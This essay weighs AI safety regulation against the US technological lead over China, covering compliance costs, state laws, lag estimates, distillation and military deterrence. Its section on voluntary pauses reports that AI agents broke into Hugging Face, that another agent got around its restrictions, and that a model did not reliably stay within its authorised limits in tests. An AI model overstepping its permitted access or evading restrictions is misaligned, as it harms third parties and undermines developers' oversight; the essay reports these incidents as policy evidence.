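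Abiri argues that clear rules instead save time by removing uncertainty. Some of his evidence is weak. IBM reported that adopting data standards cut by 58% the time it needs to clear outside data for use, but IBM sells AI governance products and was reporting on itself. He also presents a survey about digital assets as early data on AI regulation. In that survey, 57% of institutional investors called regulatory clarity the main catalyst for growth.

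Abiri's better example is the "sandbox" of Britain's financial regulator, which lets selected firms test new products under supervision. Authorisation took 40% less time than usual, and firms that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. However, the regulator picks the firms, and promising firms attract investors anyway. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, whom Abiri also cites, studied the same sandbox and put the increase in funding at only 15%.

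A government without a clear AI law can create uncertainty too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which Congress wrote for other purposes, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models for some weeks. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider such improvised action less stable than a statute. Anthropic probably lost more selling time to the suspension than it has to SB 53.

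Companies often threaten to leave over regulation, but the record so far gives little reason to expect that they will. OpenAI's chief executive said in May 2023 that the company might leave the European Union if its rules were too strict. Two years later OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and dozens of others signed the EU's code of practice. The RAISE Act's sponsors, Gounardes and Bores (2025), took this as proof that developers can live with such duties in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. The signatures are weaker evidence than they suggest, because the code is a way to comply with a law that binds the companies anyway, but they do show that the companies preferred complying to leaving a large market.

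In an industry survey, 43% of technology founders in Britain said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. Britain had no comprehensive AI law, and the survey report cited shortages of talent and capital. The law professor Anu Bradford, whom Abiri follows here, similarly argues that shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules and restrictive immigration policy contributed more to Europe's technology gap than digital regulation did.

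### The patchwork of state laws

Many American opponents of AI regulation accept that any single law is bearable but object to the number of them. The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy* notes that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025. It argues that each state has an incentive either to abolish its rules to attract investment or to use them to extract favours from companies whose data centres cannot move, while China gives its industry a single direction. By July 2026 the count had risen to more than 1,800 bills in 46 states, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

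The number of bills is a poor measure of burden, since only about 11% of those introduced in 2025 became law. Most of the laws have nothing to do with building frontier models. Slaughter and May's list includes rules on chatbots, hiring software, privacy and deepfakes. A bank that screens loan applicants in 20 states may well face a confusing set of duties, as Goodwin's *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026) describes, but the bank's legal costs don't slow model training at OpenAI.

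The relevant laws for frontier developers are the three in California, New York and Illinois, and lawyers disagree about whether even these form a patchwork. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says that the Illinois law adds to one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. The second description fits the texts better. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that all three have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, with the Illinois audit as the main exception. A company that has written a safety framework for California can send much the same document to New York.

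OpenAI, which complained of a patchwork of state laws in March 2025, now endorses the shared model, which it calls "reverse federalism". According to Morrison Foerster, all three states also let a developer meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, once one exists.

Attempts to remove the state laws have so far had little effect on them. The Senate rejected the ten-year moratorium in July 2025, and the executive order of December 2025 did not stop Illinois from passing its law seven months later. The order has probably added some uncertainty, however. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some of the laws, so developers have to prepare to comply with rules that a court may later strike down. A draft bill from two House members, one from each party, would replace the patchwork of state rules on model development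 with federal duties. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would bar states from regulating model development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

### Whether strict standards speed innovation

Abiri argues that good rules can leave firms better off. He relies on the Porter hypothesis, the economist Michael Porter's idea that well-designed environmental standards push firms into innovations that more than repay the cost of compliance. Abiri's best-known example is California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles, which helped Tesla grow.

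He supports the general claim with a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb (2018), which pools the results of earlier studies. He writes in the text that it confirms that environmental regulation consistently drives innovation, but in a footnote that it finds that strict, flexible regulation typically raises productivity. These claims differ because a firm can invent a cleaner process to satisfy a regulator and still make fewer goods per worker. He also cites a more cautious review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017), which finds that the effects on competitiveness are generally small and that the innovation is in cleaner technologies.

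That last finding limits how far the analogy applies to AI. Emissions standards produced cleaner cars because that is what they required. Safety rules for AI would presumably produce better tests and more reliable models, which would be valuable, and armed forces in particular might adopt reliable models sooner. But nothing in the environmental evidence suggests that such rules would bring forward the next jump in capability. The evidence supports the claim that rules can slow development only slightly, and gives much less support to the claim that they speed it up.

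### Chips, electricity and permits

Safety rules seem to limit a developer's speed much less than other constraints do. In The Future Society's breakdown for GPT-4, chips and other hardware made up about 90% of the investment, a year's salaries 9%, and electricity less than half a percent. A 10% rise in the price of the chips would have cost about €29 million, or roughly 28 times the estimated cost of complying with the Parliament's draft. *Sovereign by necessity?* spreads the cost of hardware differently but still attributes half to two-thirds of development cost to it. It adds that a newcomer would need the accumulated know-how of the leading laboratories, "which money alone does not buy".

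Electricity is cheap by this measure, but it can still be the tightest limit, because a data centre can't train models until it is connected to the grid. Permits and environmental reviews can delay both the building and the power lines. Someone who wants the American AI industry to move faster may therefore have a good case for deregulating construction, but these delays are not an argument against safety rules.

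### Pauses that no law required

Developers themselves chose the longest publicly known interruptions to frontier development in 2026. After its agents broke into the platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

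In September, after another agent got around its restrictions, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, a broader pause than its previous one. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

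Deregulation could not have recovered any of this time, because no rule caused the pauses. The pauses even suggest that some rules could save time. Suppose a mandatory one-week test cuts the chance of a six-week stoppage from 50% to 20%. The developer loses a week but avoids 1.8 weeks of expected delay, so it saves 0.8 weeks on average. These numbers are invented, and the test saves time only if it catches the fault. SB 53 did not prevent the agents from breaking into Hugging Face, though it had been in force for half a year.

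Supporters of deregulation can also read the pauses as evidence that companies stop when they need to, without a law. But the companies stopped only after something had gone wrong, and each risked letting competitors catch up. A legal duty to pause would remove that risk among American companies by holding them all back at once. It would not restrain Chinese competitors, so how much a few lost weeks matter would depend on how long the American lead would have lasted anyway.

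## How long a technological lead lasts

In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China in AI ranged from a couple of weeks to about nine months. They differ largely because people measured different things. Some compared countries, while others compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Many news reports gave a gap in test scores, which doesn't show how long the weaker side needs to catch up.

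### Lags in months

Researchers measure a lead in time by counting the months between the release of a follower's new model and that of the first leading model that performed as well. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On that index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. An estimate from October 2025 was about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

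The lag between countries is longer. Every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. This average and the four-month average for open-weight models cover different periods and different groups of models, since some Chinese models are closed and some open-weight models are American. The difference between them therefore doesn't show that China has recently cut its lag.

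Individual scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Epoch's margin of error puts the score anywhere from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the score of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later. The errors probably push all scores in the same direction to some extent, so the gap between two models is more certain than either score. Even so, a change in the average lag from three months to four is too small to mean much.

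The lag also depends on the skill being tested. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. On these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. On these, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model from November 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that hadn't been the best of its time, so it was more than seven months behind on that test.

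UK AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seemed to be closing. But the institute warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump two closed models had made in April 2026. By October, the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability.

Different measures can give very different estimates of the lead, as another Moonshot model shows. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute both concluded that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap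 at a couple of weeks. A week after the release, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint test of the model's hacking skills. CAISI (2026) reports that the best American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models.

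So Kimi K3 was ahead in one skill and far behind in another. Even in hacking, how far it lags depends on how reliable a model has to be. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. A defender worried about even one successful attack should treat the capability as already available, at least against weakly defended networks.

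The American centre had earlier placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, which Moriarty reported in June, is in the same range. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes Sacks's conclusion that "every month counts".

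All these lags start from a model's public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds about two months, the writer's personal estimate, to Epoch's seven.

### Why a score gap is not a time gap

Stanford University's annual AI Index gives the best-known percentages for the gap between the best American and Chinese models: 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 and 2.7% in its 2026 edition. These numbers come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026).

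On a chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% figure is much less informative because the scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

A gap in scores doesn't convert neatly into months, even when the scores are sound. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by four months and by an average of 8 points on Epoch's index. Yet OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two periods can differ this much because the frontier rises in jumps. A follower may match a leader's four-month-old model just as the leader releases a much better one.

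Percentages from other sources also don't show whether the remaining gap would take three weeks or a year to close. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that the gap between US and Chinese AI fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%.

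| Comparison | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, general ability, since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| The same, with an allowance for unreleased models | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months | Digital Watch |
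| Two Chinese open-weight models and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Best open-weight and closed models, hacking only, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| China and the United States, an adviser's estimate | 6 to 9 months | Moriarty |
| Best Chinese and American models, votes on Arena, March 2026 | 2.7% (not a measure of time) | The Next Web |

### How a capability spreads

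A lag of four to nine months is short, given that the leaders spend many times more than the followers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers stay close because they can get part of the leaders' results without paying for the research.

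Competitors can learn some of the knowledge behind a technological lead from published material, either directly or by inference. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only limited information. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, in 2024, several competitors built their own within months. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted once someone had run it.

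Staff who move also take knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, returned to China from the United States, but he is not typical. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. One returning expert can bring a valuable idea, but overall the movement of talent favours the United States, where pay is higher and researchers have more computing power for experiments.

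Reaching a given level of capability also becomes cheaper over time. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and guesses that OpenAI needed about ten times as many for o1. Followers also save on data, because firms that sell specialised training material to the leading laboratories often resell it more widely and much more cheaply some months later. Epoch calculated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer matched the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

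Stealing a model's weights would be faster than any of these routes, because the stolen copy would be as capable as the original on the day of the theft. The likelihood of theft depends mostly on security at the laboratories.

### Distillation of American models

According to Epoch, DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba by training them on R1's answers. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, close to R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored only 28.9%. A developer therefore still needs a fairly large model of its own, but it needs little data, since about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) can be enough.

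Chinese companies appear to have collected far more than that from American models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its model Claude through 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way. ChinaTalk reports that in September a campaign by Alibaba came to 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks.

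Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for stricter limits on Chinese AI, so it has reasons to make distillation look important. Its February count of MiniMax's queries also doesn't measure how much they improved MiniMax's models. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but said they "do not fully explain" Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories also publish genuine innovations. Asia Society notes that most laboratories distil from each other and that researchers in China now publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. But a country can publish many papers and still depend on copying for its best products.

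Epoch roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer reach the same broad ability with several times less computing power. The gains are greater for narrow skills, which would fit Kimi K3's uneven results, and a headline in The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain them. A likely mechanism is that the public versions of American models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, so their answers contain plenty of good website code to copy but few working attacks.

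American companies have tried to stop competitors from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy, and use software to detect suspicious customers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a drop of 90% to 99% in the data that distillers obtain. OpenAI says the success rate of testers who tried to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54% to less than 1%. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its measures. Chinese customers can buy access through resellers abroad. When a model writes software on a customer's machine, the customer sees every edit it makes and every test it runs, and a competitor can train on those without the hidden reasoning.

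### The speedboat argument

Matt Sheehan compares distillation to a speedboat towing a water skier. ChinaTalk prefers the broader term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by following the leader because there is less wind. Drafting includes distillation, cheaper data, stolen secrets, and knowledge of which ideas work.

The argument needs an estimate of how far behind Chinese developers would be without this help. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thinks leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. From past progress, it calculated that such an advantage should give a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about half that, and the institute estimated that distillation accounts for the other six and a half months. ChinaTalk suspects that the full effect of drafting is somewhat larger.

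The estimate may be wrong, because Chinese engineers may simply use their chips better. The missing months would then be due to their skill, and they would keep that advantage if American laboratories slowed down. Epoch's Anson Ho doubts this explanation, because most experiments need a lot of computing power and the richest laboratories have made most of the major discoveries. His reasoning is plausible, but no one has tested it by slowing the leader down. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were too short and too recent to show an effect on Chinese models.

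### A worked example

The following model is illustrative. Suppose a rule cuts the leader's speed by a share $c$ for $T$ months, so that the leader loses $cT$ months of progress. Suppose also that a share $k$ of the follower's speed comes from copying the leader. That part of its speed also falls by $c$, so the follower loses $kcT$ months. The lead then shrinks by the difference:

$$cT - kcT = (1-k)cT$$

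With $c = 10\%$ and $T = 12$, the leader loses 1.2 months. If the follower copies nothing ($k = 0$), the lead shrinks by the full 1.2 months. If three-quarters of the follower's speed comes from copying ($k = 0.75$), the lead shrinks by only 0.3 months, or about nine days.

Deregulation works the same way in reverse. A government that repealed such a rule would gain between 0.3 and 1.2 months of lead in a year. (In the inequality for the case for deregulation, $k$ stood for the share of saved time that survives as a lead. That share is $1-k$ here.)

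The Institute for Progress's figures suggest a value for $k$ only under a further assumption about how distillation works, and current data don't show which assumption is correct. If distillation always closes half the gap between what China could build alone and what America has built, $k$ is 0.5 and the lead shrinks by 0.6 months. American developers could then lose about 13 months of progress before their lead was gone. If distillation instead gives Chinese developers a fixed bonus of six and a half months, $k$ is zero and they keep the bonus even when American progress slows.

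This matters for an argument that Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in September 2026. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". That is exactly right if $k$ is zero, but with a larger $k$ the Americans could slow down by more than their lead and still be ahead.

The model leaves out the delay in copying. If the follower learns from models that are six months old, it spends the first six months of the rule copying work from before the rule. With $k = 0.75$, the lead would be 0.75 months shorter at the end of the year, and the loss would shrink to the predicted 0.3 months only six months later. The larger loss would matter to a leader that needed its advantage in that year.

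The model also treats $c$ and $k$ as fixed. Successful measures against distillation would reduce $k$, which would widen the American lead but also mean that any later American slowdown reduced that lead by more. The model covers only rules that slow research. A rule that makes a developer test a finished model for three months before release doesn't slow research, but it delays the follower's access to new material. With $k = 0.5$, and if all copying depends on released models, the follower loses one and a half months and the leader's advantage inside its laboratories grows by that amount. The gap between the models the public can use shrinks by the same amount, because the leader's release is delayed by three months and the follower's by only one and a half.

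ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. It argues that delays before release would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, while limits on research would reduce the lead. It concludes that the United States could regulate on its own more safely than many people think.

### Computing power is harder to copy

A good counterargument is that a lead can last because followers can copy a model but not the thousands of chips that trained it. Epoch points out that even if a poorer laboratory fully understood a new closed model on the day of its release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving. Copying ideas also helps both leaders and followers, since rich laboratories read poor ones' papers.

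China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that its real limit is advanced chips and memory, which more electricity can't replace. How long that limit lasts depends partly on American export rules. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that strictly enforcing these rules and extending them to equipment and components could delay China's self-sufficiency in chips until the late 2030s. Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop both distillation and the evasion of chip controls.

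The lower end of that range is close to the 13 months that the Institute for Progress estimates from computing power alone. The upper end requires the advantage to grow, and it comes from a company that would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. There are some signs that the advantage is growing. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, said in early 2026 that the gap may be widening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and distilled data.

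None of this clearly supports looser safety rules. If the lead rests on chips, it will survive a small delay from regulation. Each further step in ability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so even a large cut in computing power shortens the lead by relatively little. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if that advantage gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would then lose about three months. No safety rule now in force in the United States requires anything close to that cut.

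### Stealth fighters and files

Arbel and Tokson conceded that some leads, such as the one in stealth aircraft, last for decades. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) examined why in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, comparing two attempts at imitation. Before the First World War, Germany quickly built battleships to rival Britain's new Dreadnought class. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, although it could draw on cyber espionage and a globalised economy. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to the complexity of modern fighters, which have so many interacting parts that plans are of little use without the engineers' experience.

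A trained model is easier to copy than a fighter aircraft. Someone who copies the weights does not need to understand how the developer made the model work, and distillation transfers part of its performance even without the weights. The laboratory that trains the models is more like the fighter, because its data centres, software and staff habits are hard to copy. That may be why followers have matched individual models within months but have never taken the lead on Epoch's index.

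An air force that uses an AI model to direct drones still needs the drones, radio links and trained crews, which it can't download. A country could therefore have a short lead in models and a long one in military systems. In that case, a few months of faster model development would add little to the longer lead.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement could make past lags a poor guide, since a leader with more chips could run more automated researchers than its competitors and pull away. Epoch's Ho takes this possibility seriously. In April 2026 he judged that the gains from self-improvement were perhaps noticeable but "not game-changing", and he expected that to change within a few years.

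The developers' own reports suggest that the change has begun. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, Help Net Security reported.

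An outside test was less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models have come out since. Still, if agents are better at engineering than at judging what is worth finding out, human researchers remain the bottleneck and the leader's advantage grows more slowly.

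If progress were compounding strongly, the leader should also be pulling away and the lags growing. Epoch found no large change in the gap between American and Chinese models up to April 2026, and UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Frontier scores on Epoch's index have risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ahmed expects a longer lag, but he attributes it to chips and distillation. So the evidence to late 2026 is that AI does a growing share of the work in the leading laboratories but has not yet widened their lead.

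A lead could quickly become more valuable without becoming longer. At 14 points a year, a six-month lead is worth 7 points. If automated research tripled the speed of progress for everyone, the same lead would be worth 21 points, more than twice the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A rule that delayed a developer by a month would then set it back three times as many points as it does now.

AI Futures Project expects an "intelligence explosion", a period of very fast progress driven by automated research, while the United States still has far more chips than China. It concedes that China will be in a strong position if the explosion comes only in the 2030s. Some supporters of deregulation argue that a lead compounds, but their argument holds only if the explosion starts soon and the rules they want to remove are slowing research inside laboratories. A rule that only delays release would let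 a developer keep using its best model for research while competitors could not yet train their own models on its outputs.

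## Whether a lead becomes military power that deters

A lead in AI models deters a rival only if the leader's armed forces can use it to do something the rival fears. They first have to put the model into working equipment and onto secure networks. They also need a doctrine for fighting with it and people trained in that doctrine. The system has to work reliably while an enemy tries to break it, and the rival has to believe that it will.

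Any of these steps can fail while the others go well. A country may have the world's best model in its laboratories but three-year-old software in its aircraft, because nobody has approved the new model for classified networks. In 1940 France had more tanks than Germany, but it scattered many of them among its infantry while Germany massed its own. A system that does well in trials may fail when the enemy jams its signals. The rival may also not know about the capability. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers deep inside Russia with drones it had smuggled in by truck. The attack succeeded because Russia didn't know about the drones, so they could not have deterred Russia beforehand.

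The time it takes to field a model matters as much as the lead itself. Say the leader's laboratories are $L$ months ahead, its forces take $a$ months to field a new model, and the rival's forces take $b$ months. The leader's forces then have the capability first by

$$M = L + b - a$$

Epoch AI puts the average gap between the United States and China at seven months. With that lead, if fielding took the leader 24 months and the rival 12 (both invented figures), $M$ would be −5, so the rival's forces would get the capability five months earlier even though its laboratories are behind. If the leader cut its fielding time to 12 months, its forces would get the capability seven months before the rival's. By comparison, in the previous section's worked example, repealing a rule that slowed research by a tenth added 0.3 to 1.2 months of lead in a year.

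### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. If a technological lead ever deterred a rival, this one should have, because everyone had seen what the bombs did to two cities.

Yet the Soviet leader Joseph Stalin went on installing communist governments in Eastern Europe, and communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Soviet forces closed the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber used on Hiroshima, to Britain, though none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The blockade continued for another ten months while the Western allies supplied the city by air, and Stalin lifted it in May 1949. Three months later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

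The American nuclear monopoly may have prevented something worse. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, march into West Berlin, or invade Western Europe. But the Soviet Union had lost some 27 million people in the Second World War, and it is far from clear that Stalin would have wanted another war even if the United States had not had the bomb.

Historians explain the limits of the American atomic monopoly partly by a shortage of usable bombs, aircraft and prepared crews. David Alan Rosenberg, in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), puts the stockpile at two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948, none of them assembled. A team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could drop them. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio. He wrote in his memoirs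 that not one aircraft completed the mission as planned. A few months later, a committee of American officers judged that even the full atomic attack in the war plan, 133 bombs on 70 cities, would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

Soviet spies had probably told Stalin enough about American production for him to work out how small the stockpile was. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look weak. Truman told his advisers during the blockade that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, and he refused to hand it over to the armed forces. In the notation used earlier, $C$ was large, but $q$, the chance of punishment, was small for anything short of a major war.

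Another explanation is that Stalin had already closed the roads, so it was too late for deterrence. Truman had to make him reopen them, which political scientists call compellence. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do little to help their owners with compellence. So even an AI lead that deterred an attack might not let Washington dictate terms to Beijing, as some hope it would.

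The United States also could not use its nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb without starting a war, which Truman did not want to do. American officials misjudged how long the monopoly would last. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

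Some differences suggest that an AI lead would deter less than the bomb did. An AI lead is measured in months, and the follower has a slightly worse model rather than nothing. AI progress is also harder to detect. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, recalls that aircraft with paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe that the monopoly was over. No such filter will detect an advanced AI model, so a rival may not know that it is behind, and the leader may not know by how much.

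The atomic bomb was also a finished weapon with an immediate effect, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity, that armed forces must build into other systems before it becomes useful to them. Private companies develop AI and often publish their methods, while the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in isolation under government orders.

Other differences suggest that an AI lead could deter more than the nuclear monopoly did. The bomb was so destructive that threats to use it over a limited dispute were hard to believe. A government could use AI for better air defence, cyber operations or drone attacks in a small conflict, so a threat to do so would be more credible. Some people also expect a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses humans in every intellectual field, to be more decisive than the bomb was in 1949. The Modern War Institute cites a report that likens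 the sole owner of a superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If they are right, the nuclear monopoly's modest results are a poor guide to what an AI lead would achieve. But this is a forecast about systems nobody has built, and their owner would still have to get them into military use before the rival caught up.

### Who profits from a new technology

Two theories explain why the country that invents something often isn't the one that gains the most power from it. The first is from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption depends on how much money an innovation requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. If an innovation is expensive but fits existing habits, rich and established powers do well. If it requires new kinds of units, careers and tactics, many states will fail to adopt it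 even when they can afford it, and those that succeed will keep their advantage for longer.

Britain, for example, built the first true aircraft carriers, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make carriers the centre of their fleets. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs very little, but groups must be willing to reorganise around it. Newer groups adopted it, while most older groups with settled methods, such as the Irish Republican Army, did not.

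Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's name for a new drone project points to another example. On 30 September 2026 he announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single command. It is named after the battle of 1415, in which English archers with longbows beat a larger French army. English kings had spent decades making their subjects practise archery, so a French king could easily buy longbows but not trained archers. Douglas Allen and Peter Leeson argued in 2015 that French rulers also held back from adopting the longbow because a population of trained archers could rebel. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) notes that France won the war, which Hegseth did not mention.

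In Horowitz's theory, militaries that can reorganise benefit most from an AI lead, but the United States has a large, old military with established ways of doing things. This is a good reason to change how the Pentagon buys equipment and trains and promotes people, but it only weakly supports changing what OpenAI must report to California.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that with general-purpose technologies, power goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy, not, as many people assume, to the one that dominates a leading industry. Spreading them takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. Germany led in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook every other country by spreading machine tools and mass production through many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics and parts of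 the chip industry in the 1980s, but the United States gained more from computers because more of its firms used them well.

Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). They found that electricity changed warfare gradually and through many uses, and they expect the same of AI. A military draws on the country's whole industrial base, so a nation of competent AI users should eventually have better logistics, repair yards and weapons factories.

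Ding's theory supports removing barriers to using AI more than it supports racing to build the most advanced models. A shipyard that can't adopt last year's model because of procurement rules, old data systems or a lack of trained staff gains nothing from a slightly better one. Some deregulation and some public spending on training would help it. Rules on testing frontier models before release would hardly affect it, and might help a little if buyers trusted tested products more.

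Ding's theory is limited as a guide to deterrence because the effects it describes take decades. A government worried about a war over Taiwan in the next three years cannot wait for AI to spread through its economy the way electricity did. AI may spread faster than electricity did, since firms can download software but had to rebuild their factories for electric motors. This makes Ding's timing uncertain, but it doesn't restore the case for a frontier race, because faster spread would also help rivals adopt what the leader invents.

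### Looser rules for military AI

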